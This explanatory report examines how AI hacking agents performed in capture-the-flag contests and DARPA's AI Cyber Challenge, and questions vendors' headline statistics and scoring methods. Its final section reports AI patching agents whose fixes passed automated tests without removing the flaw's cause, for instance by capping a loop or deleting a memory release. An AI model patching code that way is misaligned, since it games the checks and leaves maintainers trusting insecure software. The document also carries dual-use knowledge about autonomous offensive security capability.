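The agents repeatedly started fast and then slowed down, most clearly in Airbnb's contest. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It kept running for the next two days but solved only two more, and 35 teams overtook it.

A likely explanation is that an agent running in several copies almost immediately solves every challenge within its reach, leaving only those it finds very hard. A human team works on a few challenges at a time, so its solves are spread across the event. People can also learn an unfamiliar technique on the first evening and use it the next day, while an agent that has to summarise its own work may lose track of what it has already tried.

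An agent's rank can depend on how long the contest lasts. In a hypothetical contest, an agent solves 15 challenges in the first hour and none afterwards, while a human team solves one every two hours. The agent leads 15 to 12 after 24 hours but trails 15 to 24 after 48 hours.

CAI's best-documented run followed a similar course after a slower start. It took place in October 2025, in a 48-hour contest held by Dragos, an industrial-security company, with more than 1,000 teams and 34 challenges. After two hours CAI had 2,900 points and the leading team had 7,300, partly because a person had to fetch each challenge and submit each flag for CAI. It then sped up, took first place around hour seven and led until at least hour eight, but finished sixth.

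| Team | Points after 1 hour | 7 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 2,100 | 11,700 | 18,900 | 18,900 | 6 |
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 2,100 | 8,700 | 18,900 | 19,900 | 1 |
| hxteam | 1,300 | 8,100 | 11,500 | 19,900 | 2 |
| Adamastor | 2,900 | 10,900 | 16,300 | 18,900 | 4 |

The points in the table leave out deductions for hints. CAI solved 32 challenges, 23 of them in the first seven hours and the last after 20.3 hours. hxteam had little more than half of CAI's points at the halfway mark but finished four places above CAI.

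Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. Much of that gap comes from the slow start of one of those teams, hxteam. CAI's advantage over the other four is about 18%. CAI reached 10,000 points only ten minutes before Adamastor, the fastest human team, which took more than five and a half hours.

The Pointer Overflow contest, run by the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point, lasted 64 days in autumn 2025 and had 635 teams. CAI joined on day 51 and ran for about 24 hours in total, spread over two and a half days. According to Alias Robotics' overview of its 2025 contests, *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)*, CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only 14 more after that. It got as high as 14th and finished 21st.

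The company estimates that CAI would have reached the maximum of 16,000 points after about 80 hours, compared with the 31 to 54 days that the top three teams needed. Extending CAI's average pace gives roughly the same figure, but this ignores the plateau. CAI scored 8,700 points in its first 30 hours and 2,800 in the next 30. At the second rate, the remaining 4,500 points would have taken another 48 hours, for a total of about 108, and longer if CAI had continued to slow down. It might never have solved the hardest challenges.

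The company also calculates that CAI solved challenges 17 times as fast as the leaders did on their final day. But by then the leaders had only their last few challenges left, while CAI was working through a full list that included all the easy ones.

### Pauses and peak ranks

Alias Robotics stopped CAI before the end of both contests and says it did so deliberately. Stopping early explains much of CAI's low rank at Cyber Apocalypse, but the Dragos result is harder to explain this way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI eased off around hour ten and that human teams then closed the gap. By their own figures, however, CAI had already lost the lead and trailed Gr1dGuardi4ns by 800 points at hour ten, 14 hours before the company switched it off.

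The researchers give two different reasons for switching CAI off after 24 hours. When describing their method, they present the limit as an experimental condition that would make the results easier to reproduce. When discussing limitations, they cite diminishing returns and concede that the remaining challenges needed specialist knowledge or creative insight that CAI lacked.

The second reason fits the scores better. Only two challenges were left. No team solved the first, and only the top three teams solved the second, a 1,000-point program called "Moot Force". CAI had already tried several approaches to Moot Force, with human help, and failed. A second day would have raised its score only if it had found something new.

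Hints probably hurt CAI's rank more than the pause did. The company had CAI open every available hint as soon as it attempted a challenge, and accepted the point deductions. Two of the teams that finished above CAI also had 18,900 points before deductions, but reached that total much later. Without the deductions, CAI would probably have come fourth.

The company nevertheless lists Dragos among the contests where CAI achieved "Rank #1". Its overview paper prints the final ranks next to the peak ranks, but the company used the peak ranks to calculate its headline average, which puts CAI ahead of 99% of teams. Peak ranks overstate the performance of any competitor whose position rises and falls, because they compare its best moment with everyone else's ordinary ones. The paper also promotes the company's model alias1 and advertises a 98% reduction in running costs.

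The Dragos scores come from the official leaderboard and the final ranks are on record, so none of this means that the company invented its numbers. The final ranks are the ones to quote, with a note of how long CAI was running.

### Codegate 2026 and other recent contests

The zeros from April 2025 are far out of date. GPT-5 placed 25th in an elite contest later that year, and in 2026 an AI entrant played in the final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul.

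KAIST, a South Korean university, and the Codegate Security Forum developed the Codegate entrant, "AI hacker". 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, an article for ZDNet Korea, reports that it came second in the junior division, for individuals under 19, and 18th in the general division, for teams. Because the same system entered both divisions at the same event, its results show the effect of the contest more clearly than Anthropic's seven entries do. The divisions differed in their opponents and length (12 hours for juniors, 24 for teams), and perhaps in their challenges.

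The general division had 20 human teams, and the AI finished ahead of three of them, placing 18th of 21. This was a lower relative placing than Claude's 297th of 10,460 at picoCTF, but against much stronger opponents. Nineteen of the 20 teams had qualified through an online round entered by 3,333 people from 88 countries, and the other was the previous year's champion. The AI played by invitation, without having to qualify, and could not win a prize.

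The system also competed against people who had AI of their own. In the Newsway news article *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) calls its result disappointing, but a subheading attributes the winning team's success to combining several AI models. The 18th place therefore doesn't show how the system would have done against 20 unaided teams.

김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, a report from the contest hall, describes the system as working without human intervention. No published log is available to verify this, and neither of 김's articles names the model it uses. The Codegate Security Forum helped build the system and also announced its ranks, although a separate security company wrote the challenges.

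The AI was 18th after one hour, 7th after four, and 18th again at the end. A member of the organising company's staff told 김 that it had briefly been higher than 7th. The drop resembles Claude's at Airbnb, but two features of this contest may have exaggerated the AI's early rank.

The first is dynamic scoring, under which a challenge is worth fewer points each time another team solves it, as happened with some challenges at HalCTF. Teams that have already solved the challenge usually lose points too. In a hypothetical case, an agent that is first to solve an easy challenge might have 1,000 points for it in the morning but only 150 by evening, after 15 other teams have solved it. An agent that solves easy challenges quickly but gets stuck on hard ones will therefore lose points even while it keeps working.

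The other is that human teams were holding flags back. The same staff told 김 during the first hour that many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them. Blue Water, which won in 2024 and 2025, was 17th half an hour into the contest.

Agents did much better in easier contests that year. BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, runs a CTF of easy to medium difficulty, and an agent from the start-up Veria Labs came first of 688 teams there in 2026. Sixteen teams tied on the maximum score, so Veria Labs won on the tie-break (Shapira, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, 2026). Include Security, a security firm whose team attended, reports in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) that the top ten teams had all fully automated their solving. A year earlier, only the winning team had come close to solving everything.

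Qiushi, who built a group of Claude agents, reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that they came 20th of 362 teams at BearcatCTF 2026, solving 40 of 44 challenges in 24 hours without supervision. The scores at BearcatCTF and BSidesSF were not far apart, but a team that missed four challenges at BSidesSF could have finished no higher than 17th.

There is less evidence from 2026 about the hardest contests. Include Security wrote in April that AI could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite contest, without human help. The gap was already closing by then, since agents could reportedly solve hxp's cryptography challenges unaided in December 2025. The assessment also predates the stronger models released later in 2026. No entrant appears to have published a result for an autonomous agent in the 2026 edition of PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which would show directly how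 far agents have come since Claude scored zero in both.

Organisers of some difficult contests now write challenges with particular models in mind. In April 2026, 50 finalists at DEF CON Singapore had six hours to solve five challenges in person. One finalist, uzyn (2026), spoke to several organisers and reports in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* that they had put a lot of effort into making the challenges hard for language models, especially Claude Opus and Mythos. In such contests, an agent's rank depends partly on which models the organisers tested the challenges against.

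## What did the NeuroGrid contest find by giving AI and human teams the same challenges on separate boards?

Claude and CAI faced different challenges and opponents in each contest, so their ranks are hard to compare. Hack The Box removed some of those differences at NeuroGrid, a jeopardy contest it held from 20 to 23 November 2025. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents competed on separate boards but had the same 36 challenges and 72 hours. Hack The Box calculated that the AI teams solved challenges at about three times the rate of the human-only teams. However, the best human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32.

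Most of the published results come from Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for heads of corporate security that draws on the company's March 2026 benchmark report.

### How the contest worked

The challenges covered nine domains: cryptography, reverse engineering, binary exploitation, web, forensics, coding, secure coding, blockchain and AI. In secure coding, players repair a vulnerable program instead of attacking it, and an automatic checker tests the repair. Each challenge had one of four difficulty levels, from very easy to hard.

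The contest registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams. Of these, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. The company's threefold figure covers all of them, including those that solved nothing.

The AI teams connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets language models use other software. Hack The Box had added an MCP server to its contest platform that June. An agent can use the server to look up challenges, start and stop the machines they run on, and submit flags (b3rt0ll0, pzyc0 and Gmar, 2025, *Introducing the MCP Server for CTF competitions at Hack The Box*). To solve a web challenge, for example, an agent asks the server to start the vulnerable website, attacks the site with the tools in its own harness, and submits the flag through the server, which reports whether it is correct.

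MCP therefore automates the routine tasks that a person had to do for CAI at the Dragos contest a month earlier. Using MCP doesn't show who did the hacking, because a person could find a flag and have the agent submit it.

Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings for organisers: forbid AI, make it optional, or admit only participants who use MCP. The two NeuroGrid boards presumably used the first and last. But turning off the MCP server can't stop a player from pasting a challenge into ChatGPT, and b3rt0ll0 and colleagues report that 63% of participants were already using AI tools during the company's events. Some of the "human-only" teams probably had AI help, in which case the gap between the boards understates the difference AI makes.

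### Results by rank, difficulty and domain

Hack The Box compared the two boards as a whole and then compared only the best-ranked teams on each.

| Teams compared | AI solve rate, as a multiple of the human rate | AI speed, as a multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The company concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable.

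The AI teams' advantage also varied with difficulty. It was 2.40 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Most teams on both boards solved few challenges. Even on very easy challenges, the average solve rate was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams. On easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%.

The ratio ranged across domains from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. The AI and blockchain domains were also near the top, while coding (2.09) and reverse engineering (2.17) were near the bottom. The company attributes the low ratios in coding and reverse engineering, and the drop at the hard level, to human creativity.

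That explanation fits the results poorly. Forensics had the lowest ratio, but the company doesn't count it as a creative domain. The AI teams failed completely on three challenges. 0ca, who finished fifth on the AI board, identifies them as two in binary exploitation and one in blockchain. Blockchain was one of the AI teams' best domains, and one of the binary exploitation challenges was only of medium difficulty. 0ca suggests that AI teams have trouble with binary exploitation because debuggers print so much text that they use up the model's context window.

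Some agents also failed because their owners were saving money. 0ca tried models from four developers, starting with a free one, and did not expect any of them to solve hard challenges. On the last day, 0ca tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex for the first time, and it solved two hard challenges and two medium ones. The best AI team's 32 solves are therefore a lower bound on what models could do in November 2025, and those models are now a year old.

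### CAI's win

CAI, the agent from Alias Robotics, won the AI board with 33,917 points and 41 of the 45 flags. Hack The Box's figure of 32 challenges very probably refers to the same result. At least three of the four flags CAI missed belonged to the three challenges that no AI team solved, and the fourth would leave one more challenge incomplete. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the reward as a $50,000 top prize, while 0ca describes it as $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams.

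This time the company kept CAI running for 43 hours. CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour and took a permanent lead at hour six. Its scoring rate then fell about tenfold, from about 3,500 points an hour in the first six hours (20,842 points) to about 350 an hour in the other 37 (13,075 points). This drop resembles the plateaus in CAI's earlier contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI maintained an average of 787 points an hour while its rivals slowed down, but that average covers the whole run, so it doesn't show that CAI slowed down too.

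The same paper credits CAI with a twentyfold speed advantage over human teams, because CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, a score it says took human teams more than 24 hours. But earlier in the paper, the competitor that needed more than 24 hours is 0ca, another AI entrant, who was economising on models at the time. CAI was much faster than 0ca's agent, but that comparison doesn't measure its speed against human teams.

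### How Hack The Box calculated the 3.2

Hack The Box used a method it calls mean-of-ratios. For each challenge, it divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did. It then averaged the results across challenges:

R = (1/36) × Σ (aᵢ/120) / (hᵢ/958)

Here aᵢ and hᵢ are the numbers of AI and human-only teams that solved challenge i, and the sum runs over all 36 challenges.

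The following example is invented. It has 100 AI teams, 1,000 human teams and two challenges.

| Challenge | AI teams that solved it | Human teams that solved it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-in page | 40 (40%) | 200 (20%) | 2 |
| Firmware | 10 (10%) | 10 (1%) | 10 |

The mean of the two ratios is 6, but the average AI team solved 0.5 challenges and the average human team 0.21, a ratio of only 2.4. If five human teams rather than ten had solved the firmware challenge, a change of just five teams in a thousand, its ratio would have been 20 and the mean 11.

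Hack The Box chose the method to stop the most popular challenges from dominating the result, which is reasonable, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any humans solved. Which side looks better can also depend on which side's solve rate is the denominator. If AI teams have twice the human solve rate on one challenge and half of it on another, the mean AI-to-human ratio is 1.25, which favours AI, but the mean human-to-AI ratio is also 1.25, which favours humans.

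NeuroGrid had at least one challenge like the invented firmware one. In diemoeve's *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, a solo player who finished in the top four on the human board reports that only three entrants on that board solved "Shugo no Michi", a medium-difficulty secure-coding challenge. Three solves among 958 teams is a rate of 0.3%, so each AI team that solved it, including 0ca's agent, added about 2.7 to the challenge's ratio.

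Suppose five AI teams solved the challenge. Its ratio would be about 13, and the other three secure-coding challenges would need to average only 2.4 to produce the published 5.15. If six human teams had solved it instead of three, the secure-coding figure would have been about 3.5.

The peak at medium difficulty might also come from this one challenge. If five AI teams solved it, which is a guess, leaving it out would lower the medium figure from 3.89 to about 2.8, below the figure for hard challenges. Hack The Box advises employers to give AI tools to mid-career staff first, largely because of that peak, but the recommendation should not depend on a handful of solves.

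### A simpler estimate

Hack The Box also published solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, which allow a rough check on the 3.2 figure. However, it is inconsistent about which teams these rates cover. On the briefing's cover, it applies both rates to teams that completed at least one challenge, but in a press release it attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams".

The briefing's version fits the other data. 0ca's list of challenges includes nine rated very easy and nine rated easy. If the solve rates published for those two levels cover all 958 human-only teams, the average team with at least one solve completed about five of those 18, which is already 14% of the full list. The top teams must have solved far more than 16% of the challenges.

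Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human-only teams solved at least one. (The company gives the AI share as 73.3%, but 87 of 120 is 72.5%, a difference too small to matter.) Counting the teams that solved nothing lowers the average solve rates to about 20% for AI teams and 7% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 2.7 using the unrounded rates.

The AI teams' advantage is still large by this measure, but much of it comes from human-only teams that attempted challenges but solved none. Among teams with at least one solve, the ratio is only 1.7.

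### Was it a controlled comparison?

Hack The Box says NeuroGrid is the largest controlled comparison yet of AI agents and people on realistic security work. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes it more modestly as a cleaner test than Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, in which people and agents played on the same teams. NeuroGrid was cleaner in that it put them on separate boards with the same challenges and time limit, and neither side could have found solutions online beforehand.

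But the teams chose their own board. A controlled experiment would have randomly assigned which teams could use agents, so that the two groups had similar skill and motivation on average. At NeuroGrid, teams on the AI board had to get an agent working and connect it to the server before attempting a challenge, which probably discouraged casual entrants. This could explain why 54% of the human-only teams that made an attempt solved nothing, compared with 28% of the AI teams. Strong players may also have preferred to test themselves without AI, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Nobody measured the teams' skill beforehand, so neither effect can be estimated.

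The comparison of elite teams also relies on a small sample, since the top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams, compared with about 48 in the matching human group. One unusually good or bad agent could noticeably change the 1.69 and 4.1 figures. Comparing the single best team from each side is uneven too, because the best of 958 human teams is likely to be more exceptional than the best of 120 AI teams.

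Hack The Box treats the fall from 3.2 to 1.69 as evidence that AI helps experts less than beginners. Some fall was inevitable, because solve rates can't exceed 100%. If half of the top human teams solve a challenge, the ratio of AI to human solve rates can't be higher than 2. The company also equates the whole field with early-career staff, the top 25% with mid-career staff and the top 5% with elite staff. But a team's rank is weak evidence of its members' career stage, and the whole field includes the elite teams.

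### Speed

For each challenge, Hack The Box compared the median solve times of AI teams and human-only teams, counting only the teams that solved it. For example, two of the six elite AI teams might solve a challenge in an hour, while 30 of the 48 elite human teams solve it in a median of eight hours. AI would then look eight times as fast, even though an elite human team was nearly twice as likely to solve the challenge.

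If Hack The Box timed NeuroGrid as it had timed Cyber Apocalypse, the human times also include sleep and meals. An agent can work overnight, which is a real advantage in a 72-hour contest, but that doesn't mean it needs only a quarter of the working time that humans need.

The sources disagree about whether AI teams as a whole were faster than human teams. Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security reports that they were marginally slower on average. The two may have used different averages. Hack The Box also says in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Both sources report that the elite AI teams were several times faster, a gap large enough to remain even with considerable measurement error.

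### Autonomous agents or people with agents

Descriptions of the AI teams also conflict. Hack The Box writes in the briefing that they operated with human-in-the-loop oversight, and in the press release that they "often" did. 0ca writes that agents competed autonomously in NeuroGrid, but one of the five phases of 0ca's entry is labeled "Human-in-the-Loop". In that phase, 0ca solved five challenges by working more interactively with Cursor, a programming tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call CAI an autonomous agent but also write that humans teleoperate it.

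The two boards therefore compared people who had agents with people who officially had none. The results can't show how much of the AI teams' advantage came from the agents and how much from the people directing them. Hack The Box's term "AI-augmented teams" is more accurate than "AI teams", though it suggests that without AI these teams would have resembled the human-only ones.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing recommends that employers train staff to work with AI. On 3 December, ten days after the contest ended, SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the company's HTB AI Range, where people and AI systems practise defending networks together. The Australian news site iTnews later carried the briefing as content Hack The Box had "created and paid for". This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the solve counts, and the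 company prominently features the human team that beat every agent. But a training company benefits if the findings persuade employers that they need both AI tools and skilled people to supervise them.

### A test without human help

Tang and colleagues later ran one of the top performers on NeuroGrid's AI board, a proprietary agent, at their campus contest without people directing it. They gave it up to three attempts at each newly written challenge. When it used Sonnet 4.5, they limited spending to $3 for the first attempt, $5 for the second and $10 for the third. With that model, it earned second place on the human scoreboard in about four hours of total running time and for about $95.

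This is better evidence of what an agent can do alone than anything from NeuroGrid, because the researchers fixed the budget in advance and no one encouraged the agent when it got stuck. But some of the humans also had AI help, since the researchers had given 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant. The human side was also less experienced than the best teams on NeuroGrid's human board, and 17 of those 41 participants had never played in a CTF. The agent's second place therefore gives little idea of how it would compare with the team that solved all 36 challenges at NeuroGrid.

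## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge test, and what decided it?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested cyber defence. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help, and no human teams competed. Team Atlanta won the final with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Much of that lead came from reliability, since its system scored from start to finish while the second- and third-place systems stopped partway through.

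DARPA had held one earlier all-machine contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. The competing systems both attacked and defended software, but the programs were simplified and ran on an artificial type of computer, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its own system. The winner, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament, according to DARPA (2016). AIxCC used software that hospitals and utilities depend on, gave the systems access to language models, and awarded no points for attacking a rival.

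### From 42 teams to seven

The semifinal took place in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed the contest in a 2026 USENIX Security paper, count 42 teams. DARPA (2024) reported receiving nearly 40 systems. CyberScoop, a news site, gives 90 teams, which may include some that registered but never submitted anything.

The organisers planted flaws in five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real bug, in the database SQLite3. The seven best teams each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems.

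In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were good at patching flaws but weak at finding them. The organisers changed this rule for the final, allowing any system to submit a patch for any flaw.

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each system had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. Each analysed 53 challenge projects, 48 of which counted towards the score. Those 48 came from 24 open-source projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java.

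Teams had three unscored practice rounds to fix their systems, but lost access to the systems when the scored round opened. The systems could reach the approved language models and the files needed to build the software, but not the wider internet. If a system crashed on the second day, nobody could restart it.

### What counted as a flaw

Each scored challenge came with source code and at least one test driver, a small program that feeds input to part of the software. AIxCC's rules call this a harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a model. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that lets an input sent through a test driver crash the software. That input is the proof of vulnerability.

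*AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the flaws the organisers planted in curl. In one, the added code copied one line of a web server's reply into a space of 64 bytes without checking the line's length. A server reply in which that line is longer than 64 bytes would prove the flaw, and adding the missing check would patch it.

Each challenge was either a full scan or a delta scan. In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to search an entire codebase. In a delta scan, it received a specific change to the code and had six hours, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. Two thirds of the scored challenges were delta scans. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so the system had a strong hint about where to look.

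The original versions of these projects are public, so a system could have found the planted code by comparing the two versions. DARPA banned this. It also banned repairs that hide a problem, such as deleting every instruction that releases memory to stop a program from releasing the same memory twice.

### How the scoring worked

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of suspected flaws, eight of them genuine, and a system earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a report was right. All three lost value over time, according to the multiplier

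τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. For the reports, the clock started when the organisers sent them out.

A system could earn extra points by correctly identifying which of its findings were related. Bundling a proof with the patch for the same flaw earned a bonus of half their combined value, and linking the bundle to one of the organisers' reports earned up to 3 more points. Incorrect bundles lost points.

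Finally, DARPA multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. If r is 0.9, A is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the system loses 0.01% of its points. If r is 0.5, A is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so it loses 6.25%. The penalty becomes severe only at very low accuracy, such as r = 0.2, where the system loses 41%.

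In a hypothetical six-hour challenge, a system submits a proof after 90 minutes and a working patch after three hours. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling them adds 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the system had also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, half of its six submissions would have been inaccurate, lowering its total to about 8.8.

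These rules put only a small penalty on guessing, but a patch had to stop the crashes from every known proof of the same flaw, including those found by rival systems. Extra proofs of a flaw carried no penalty, while redundant patches counted as inaccurate.

The scoring weights also strongly favoured repair. A proof, patch and bundle submitted instantly for one flaw were worth 12 points together, while the proof alone was worth 2. A system that proved every flaw and repaired none would have earned about a sixth of the available points.

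### The final scores

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, received $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, received $3 million, and Theori, an American and South Korean security company, received $1.5 million. The breakdown comes from Zhang and colleagues, and its four middle columns already include the accuracy penalties.

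| Team | Proofs | Patches | Report judgments | Bundles | Final score | Score before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 393.2 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 220.0 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 227.0 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 167.2 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 136.0 |
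| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 105.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

Theori was 7.0 points ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties and 8.7 points behind after them, so it finished third instead of second and won $1.5 million less. Fewer than a third of its 63 patches counted as accurate, though most of the inaccurate ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Theori's system generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. If so, the penalty was largely for duplicate patches and doesn't show that its repairs were unusually poor.

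The order would also have been quite different if only proofs had counted. 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth overall but had the second-highest proof score. The team says it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches, and with few patches it could make few bundles.

### Seven designs

All seven systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one causes a crash. They differed in how much of the work the models did.

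Team Atlanta's Atlantis ran many independent methods side by side, including eight different patching agents, because the team thought any method that found something new was worth including. Shellphish's Artiphishell was similarly broad, with 53 components. Trail of Bits took nearly the opposite approach with Buttercup, which divided the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where conventional tools weren't enough. Theori's RoboDuck gave its agents the most freedom. It started from a list of suspected bugs and let agents filter, prove and repair them.

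all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain had one of the smallest teams, and AI wrote over 90% of its code. Its system tried 23 separate strategies, each in its own script. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing to find bugs and used models in supporting roles. Lacrosse tried cheap models first and moved to expensive ones when they failed.

The scores don't support judging these designs by their final ranking. Atlantis and Artiphishell followed similar philosophies but finished first and fifth.

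### Why the leaders stopped

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the scores to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but Trail of Bits stopped making progress after the third of the contest's seven phases and Theori after the fourth. Atlantis scored in all seven.

The most likely trigger was a third-phase challenge based on Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The challenge had 47 test drivers, each of which took up about 20.9 gigabytes when built. Together they needed almost a terabyte, enough to fill the disks of a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. Theori's system also seems to have still been working on first-phase challenges during the third phase, which would have made the problem worse.

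This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and the surviving records aren't enough to establish why a system with many parallel parts stopped. Lacrosse's failure is better documented. The computer that distributed its tasks ran out of memory and never recovered. Lacrosse proved only one flaw in the whole contest and submitted more than 1,200 proofs of it.

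The winning system, Atlantis, also had serious faults. It silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, and those challenges contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. Team Atlanta later wrote that it felt more relief than excitement at winning, because the long run had demanded extreme reliability.

The ranking may therefore depend partly on the order of the challenges. The organisers had no particular reason for putting a challenge in one phase rather than another. If the Wireshark challenge that probably stopped two leading systems had come in the last phase, both might have kept scoring for days. Team Atlanta might well have won anyway, since its system could handle the challenge, but its lead would probably have been smaller.

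Such a failure is still relevant to the contest's purpose, because a maintainer who wants a tool to check every new release needs one that can build a very large project without crashing. But the failure is much weaker evidence of how well the system reasons about code.

Zhang and colleagues are not neutral. Taesoo Kim, who directed the study, is also first author of Team Atlanta's paper, and several other authors belonged to the team. A gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the research. Other authors came from two losing teams and from Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA. The study reports the winner's failures openly and draws on the official database, so the scores are probably sound. Its interpretation deserves more caution, particularly its emphasis on balancing "research, engineering, and strategy", which it finds the winning team did best.

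### What fuzzing could have found by itself

A low score could mean that a system could not find a flaw or that it had already crashed. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. They ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the test drivers that could reach the flaws. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they combined the results of three runs.

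Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where many inputs have to follow a strict format before the program will process them. The organisers deliberately included some easy C flaws to test whether systems could repair flaws and tell similar ones apart.

The finalists together proved 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Language models were probably the main reason, since three teams that had added little else to basic fuzzing each found several of these flaws. Triggering some of the flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with the harmful part inside. In others, the vulnerable code ran only if the input satisfied a mathematical condition or matched a particular text pattern. Random changes rarely produce such an input, but a model can read the condition in the source code and write a script that generates an input to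 satisfy it.

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system was given the changed lines. The systems of mid-2025 were therefore much better at working out how to trigger a flaw in a short piece of code than at searching a large project for flaws that fuzzing would miss.

Fuzzing and every finalist failed on seven of the planted flaws. Two were in curl, although Stenberg found all the flaws planted there "rather straight forward" and thought many current tools would detect them. He was judging how easy they were to see in the code, so his comment doesn't mean they were easy to prove. Proving one of the two required an input that still caused the crash after the program had decrypted it, and the models made mistakes over the several steps involved. Stenberg also looked at only one of the 24 projects.

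Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. This is plausible, given that two of the actual top three stopped partway. But their experiment was easier than the competition. The fuzzer ran only on test drivers known to reach a planted flaw, and the patching agents received a working proof for every flaw. A contestant would have had to manage dozens of challenges at once without knowing which contained flaws. One of the patching agents they describe as simple also came from Atlantis.

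### Repairs that passed the tests

The same study found that automatic tests are a poor guide to whether a patch is correct. The researchers gave two patching agents, one of them Claude Code, a proof and crash report for each of the 63 flaws. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two security experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the tests | Correct on review | Wrong on review |
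|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval (from Atlantis) | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agents often just limited how many times the loop could run. One patch for an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another stopped a crash by removing the instruction that released some memory, so the program used more and more of it.

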